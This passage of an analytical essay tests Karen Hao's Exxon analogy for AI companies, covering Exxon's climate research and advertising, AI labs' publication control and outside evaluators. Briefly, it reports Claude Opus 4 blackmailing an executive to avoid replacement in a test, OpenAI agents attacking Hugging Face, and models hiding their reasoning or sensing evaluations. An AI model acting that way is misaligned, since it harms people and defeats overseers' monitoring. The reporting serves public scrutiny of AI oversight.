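Companies also kept pursuing efficiency. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. On one test of PhD-level science, the cost of scoring 75% fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Companies have an obvious motive to cut these costs, since cheaper answers mean higher profits or more customers.

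Hao could reply that Epoch AI's figure concerns the cost of using models, while the efficiency research she says the field abandoned aimed for models that learn from little data. A model can be cheap to use even if it was very expensive to train. Developers also often train small models on the output of large ones, so some of today's cheap models depend on earlier spending on scale.

We can't infer from the proofs or the falling costs what that work would have produced with more support. Large models have had most of the money and chips for years, along with many of the best researchers, so today's results partly reflect that difference in resources. A fair test would have given both approaches similar resources over a similar period, but nobody ran one. Hao is wrong that the move to scale had no scientific basis, but she may be right that the field moved further and faster than the evidence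 at the time warranted.

Governments subsidised solar power while oil companies were promoting carbon capture. Both had years of support, so their results can be partly compared. Solar grew much faster than forecasters expected, while the world's carbon capture projects together still bury less carbon dioxide in a year than a single power plant can produce, as Worth and colleagues report. AI lacks a similar comparison because no funder seems to have backed small-data AI on anything like the scale of government support for solar.

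## What gets published and whether the public is misled

Exxon's climate scientists made forecasts as good as those of academics and published many of their results. The company misled people mainly through advertisements and executives' statements. Hao expects company money to spoil the research itself, so the oil industry's best-documented deception only partly fits her comparison. AI companies have more control over what outsiders can learn, and some have used it to hold back unwelcome work, though AI companies also publish findings that embarrass them.

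### Exxon's forecasts

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examines every known warming projection that ExxonMobil's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003. There were 16, in seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of them, usually with academic co-authors, and took the other four from outside research.

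Ten of the 16 projections (63%) matched the observed rate of warming within the margin of error. If scenarios from the same graph count as one, ten of 12 matched (83%). The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with an average of 0.19°C for 18 academic and government projections from roughly the same period.

The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, which measures how much better a forecast does than assuming temperatures will stay the same. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one that does no better than that assumption scores zero. If the world warms by 0.2°C a decade and a model predicted 0.15°C, the model's error is a quarter of the error from assuming no change, so it scores about 75%. Exxon's projections averaged 67% and the independent ones 69%.

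In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen gave the US Congress forecasts for three scenarios, which later scored between 38% and 66%. Comparing these scores with Exxon's average slightly favors Exxon, because five of the company's projections date from 1994 or later, when scientists knew more. But the 11 projections its scientists reported before 1988 still average about 61%, near the top of Hansen's range.

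The projections gave no reason to doubt that human-caused warming would happen. Exxon's scientists also expected it to become detectable in 2000, give or take five years. The United Nations' climate panel announced in 1995 that it had detected a human effect.

Ed Garvey, who measured carbon dioxide in the ocean and air for Exxon in the late 1970s, said the company did not try to steer his team's research, according to Scientific American's *Exxon's Own Models Predicted Global Warming—It Ignored Them*. He left after a few years, when Exxon discontinued the project.

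A company can evidently pay for accurate research on a problem its own product causes. But publicly funded researchers far outnumbered Exxon's scientists and could have spotted a model that predicted suspiciously little warming. When Exxon ended a project, others kept studying the question. If oil companies had paid most climate scientists, as Hao imagines, both safeguards would have been weaker.

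### What Exxon told the public

*Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) compared the company's research with its public messages. Supran and Oreskes read 187 documents, including internal memos, scientific papers and *New York Times* advertorials (paid advertisements written and laid out like opinion pieces). They recorded whether each document presented climate change as real and human-caused, and allowed for doubt that was reasonable at the time. For example, they did not count doubts about human responsibility against the company if they appeared in documents from 1995 or earlier.

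Among the documents that took a position, 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal documents accepted human-caused warming. Only 12% of the advertorials did, while 81% expressed doubt. These percentages are based on few documents (47 papers and 20 internal documents), but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

Executives contradicted the company's research too. In 2015 Rex Tillerson, then ExxonMobil's chief executive, said that climate models were not good enough to show how 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from 450. Supran and colleagues point out that a projection Exxon's own scientists made in 1982 implied a difference of 1.3°C.

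Supran and Oreskes stressed that they were studying how the company communicated, not whether it had suppressed research. ExxonMobil called their study "inaccurate and preposterous" and said Supran and Oreskes had admitted they were wrong to accuse it of hiding its science. Oreskes and Supran (2017), in *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public*, replied that they had never made that accusation. Exxon kept some of its work private, and marked the 1982 briefing containing the projection as proprietary. But anyone with access to a university library could have read the papers it published.

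ExxonMobil responded formally in 2020 with a comment by Vijay Swarup, its vice-president for research and development, in the journal that had published the study. As Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* reports, Swarup objected that the study covered only a small fraction of the company's advertorials, from a collection compiled by Greenpeace. He also objected that it blamed Exxon for statements Mobil had made before the two companies merged in 1999.

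The objection about the merger deserved an answer because the internal research was Exxon's and the earlier advertorials were Mobil's. The discrepancy between them did not by itself show that either company had contradicted what it knew. In *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) cited a 1983 Mobil report warning that doubling carbon dioxide could warm the world by 1.7 to 3.3°C and noting that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. After the merger, the combined company ran advertorials that cast doubt on the science, including one in 2000 that described climate models as unreliable.

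To answer the complaint about sampling, Supran and Oreskes searched more widely and screened 1,448 advertisements. Most had nothing to do with climate change. Of the 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on whether warming is real and human-caused, 28 (72%) expressed doubt and eight accepted it. From 1972 to 2009, the share expressing doubt was lower, at 51%, partly because later advertorials discussed ways to cut emissions, which the researchers counted as implicit acceptance. The wider search lowered the original figure but did not change the conclusion.

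Both sides had potential conflicts of interest. A Rockefeller family charity helped fund the 2017 study, and Oreskes did three and a half hours of paid consulting that year for a law firm that represents opponents of the oil companies. ExxonMobil paid for the critical review that Swarup cited, but in his comment he said only that it was written at the company's request. These ties matter less than usual because anyone can read the advertorials and papers and check the classifications.

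### Publication control in AI

Researchers could expose Exxon's contradictions because its scientists had published and its memos had leaked. If an AI company stops a paper before publication, outsiders have less to compare its statements with.

Hao's main example is the dispute over Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team. In The Diary Of A CEO's *AI Whistleblower*, Hao says Google hired Gebru to critique its AI systems, then fired her to try to stop a paper on the harms of large language models. Google later fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell.

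Google gave a different account. Jeff Dean, then its head of AI, told staff in December 2020 that the authors had submitted the paper a day before the deadline, without allowing the usual two weeks for internal review. He said it ignored recent work on reducing the models' energy use and bias. Google asked the authors to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its employees. Gebru set conditions for staying, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper. The company said it had accepted her resignation, but she says she had not resigned. When Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, it accused her of moving confidential files out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google treated Gebru.

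Even by Google's own account, the company tried to keep its name off a paper that criticised a technology it was developing. The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, still came out in March 2021 and became one of the best known in the field. Other interventions drew less attention. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics and had asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light in at least three papers. A manager told one group to "take great care to strike a positive tone".

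The rules at Google DeepMind have since become stricter. In *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* (2025), the Financial Times reported that generative AI papers considered strategic now faced a six-month embargo. Former researchers said the laboratory was most reluctant to release papers that rivals could exploit, or that made its Gemini model look bad beside a competitor's. DeepMind said its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. Withholding papers that rivals could exploit is ordinary commercial secrecy and mostly delays progress in the field, but withholding unflattering comparisons could leave customers and regulators with too favourable a view of Gemini.

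WIRED reported a similar complaint about OpenAI's economic research in *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* (2025). Its sources said the company had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's potential economic harms. One economist, Tom Cunningham, left in September 2025 and told colleagues that the team was under growing pressure to act as an advocate for the company. OpenAI defended the team's work as rigorous and said it had expanded the scope of its economic research.

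OpenAI then dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company alleged a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, but that talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Neither side's account mentions a finding that OpenAI suppressed, but the researchers said they feared its messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

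Companies can also pressure critics they do not employ. On The Diary Of A CEO, Hao said OpenAI served legal papers on the head of a small watchdog group that had questioned its plan to become a for-profit company. OpenAI demanded his communications involving Elon Musk, who was suing the company, but he had none. Hao sees this as part of a campaign of intimidation, while OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding its critics. Hao added that companies withhold interviews from journalists who talk to people the companies don't want them to talk to.

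Hao is right that companies sometimes obstruct inconvenient research, but how often they do so is unknown. Most of the evidence comes from former employees and anonymous sources, who are more likely to describe a blocked paper than the many that passed review without trouble.

### Unfavourable findings and warnings of danger

AI companies also publish research that makes their products look dangerous. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a test in which an AI system working for a fictional company learned that an executive planned to replace it and found evidence that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, then one of Anthropic's newest models, blackmailed the executive in 96% of trials. Anthropic released the code so that others could repeat the experiment.

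A cynic could point out that rivals' models did about as badly, and that Anthropic markets itself as the safety-conscious company. OpenAI had less to gain from reporting that its own AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune argued in September 2026 that OpenAI's reports should make every company rethink how it secures such agents. Disclosures like these are hard to reconcile with Hao's statement that AI research is "just PR", though the same companies may still withhold other findings.

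The heads of AI companies have also talked about the dangers of their technology in a way that oil executives did not. In 2000 Lee Raymond, ExxonMobil's chief executive, wrote that scientists did not understand climate change well enough to justify drastic measures. Sam Altman wrote in 2015, before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid.

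In the same interview, Hao answers that these warnings serve the companies. If AI could bring either ruin or abundance, executives can argue that only they should control it. She thinks Altman chose his words in 2015 to win over Musk, who was already warning about AI and went on to co-found OpenAI with him. The similarity between Altman's language and Musk's supports her reading of that episode, but it is little evidence of whether the danger is real.

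The warnings have also invited controls that the companies may not want. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that members of Congress called for sweeping action after people linked to Anthropic raised new alarms in September 2026. Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for an AI "kill switch". Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a ban on superintelligence and a moratorium on data centres, arranged a briefing for senators. A company that wanted only to protect its freedom to build would take a considerable risk by provoking this reaction.

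Hao's argument is also hard to test. If a company benefits from both denying a danger and admitting it, an executive's statement cannot count as evidence either way. Experiments that outsiders can repeat are more useful evidence.

### Can anyone independent check?

Hao told Drilled that outsiders cannot audit companies' claims. But outsiders do a good deal of checking, usually with less information than the companies have.

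The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests some models before their release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, and can better control what their visible reasoning reveals. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be undergoing a safety evaluation. The institute was able to publish an unwelcome result about a new model, which counts against the claim that independent checks are impossible. But a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which is also a problem for the companies' own safety tests.

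Other groups can check a company's claims without special access. When Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations in April 2026, it said the model's hacking ability was too dangerous for general release. The restriction could have been a genuine precaution or effective advertising. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and concluded that the model was much better at exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

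Epoch AI has also taken company money. OpenAI paid for its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and Epoch acknowledged in early 2025 that it should have been more open about this. Epoch would count as tied to the industry under Hao's broad definition, but it still published a sceptical assessment of a leading company's claims.

METR has had the closest look inside a company. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. Under the agreement, described in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published the following month, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely because AI was helping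 with the research.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. This may be a good reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI development could be dangerous. But the redactions also leave readers unable to judge the estimate for themselves. They have to trust METR, which can see the data only with Anthropic's permission.

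### Which way does the distortion run?

METR also reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026 and found that it understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Hao usually describes the opposite error. This one is closer to Exxon's, because the public account made a development with serious risks look smaller than the internal evidence suggested. An important difference is that Exxon spent years paying for advertisements that contradicted its scientists, whereas Anthropic let an outside group inspect its data and publish the criticism within months.

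Companies have motives both to overstate and to understate their progress. Investors and customers reward confident promises. The uncertain part of the Mythos claims shows how an impressive result can lead people to believe more than the evidence supports. But a company that reports very rapid progress may alarm regulators, help its competitors or trigger restrictions in its own safety policy.

A company could also exaggerate the benefits of its technology while playing down the harm. If WIRED's sources are right, OpenAI had reason to emphasise what AI could do for the economy and to say less about the jobs it might eliminate. Hao would then be right to distrust the industry's promises. But a powerful model would make both the benefits and the job losses more likely, so anyone who expected little from AI because of that distrust would be badly prepared for the losses.
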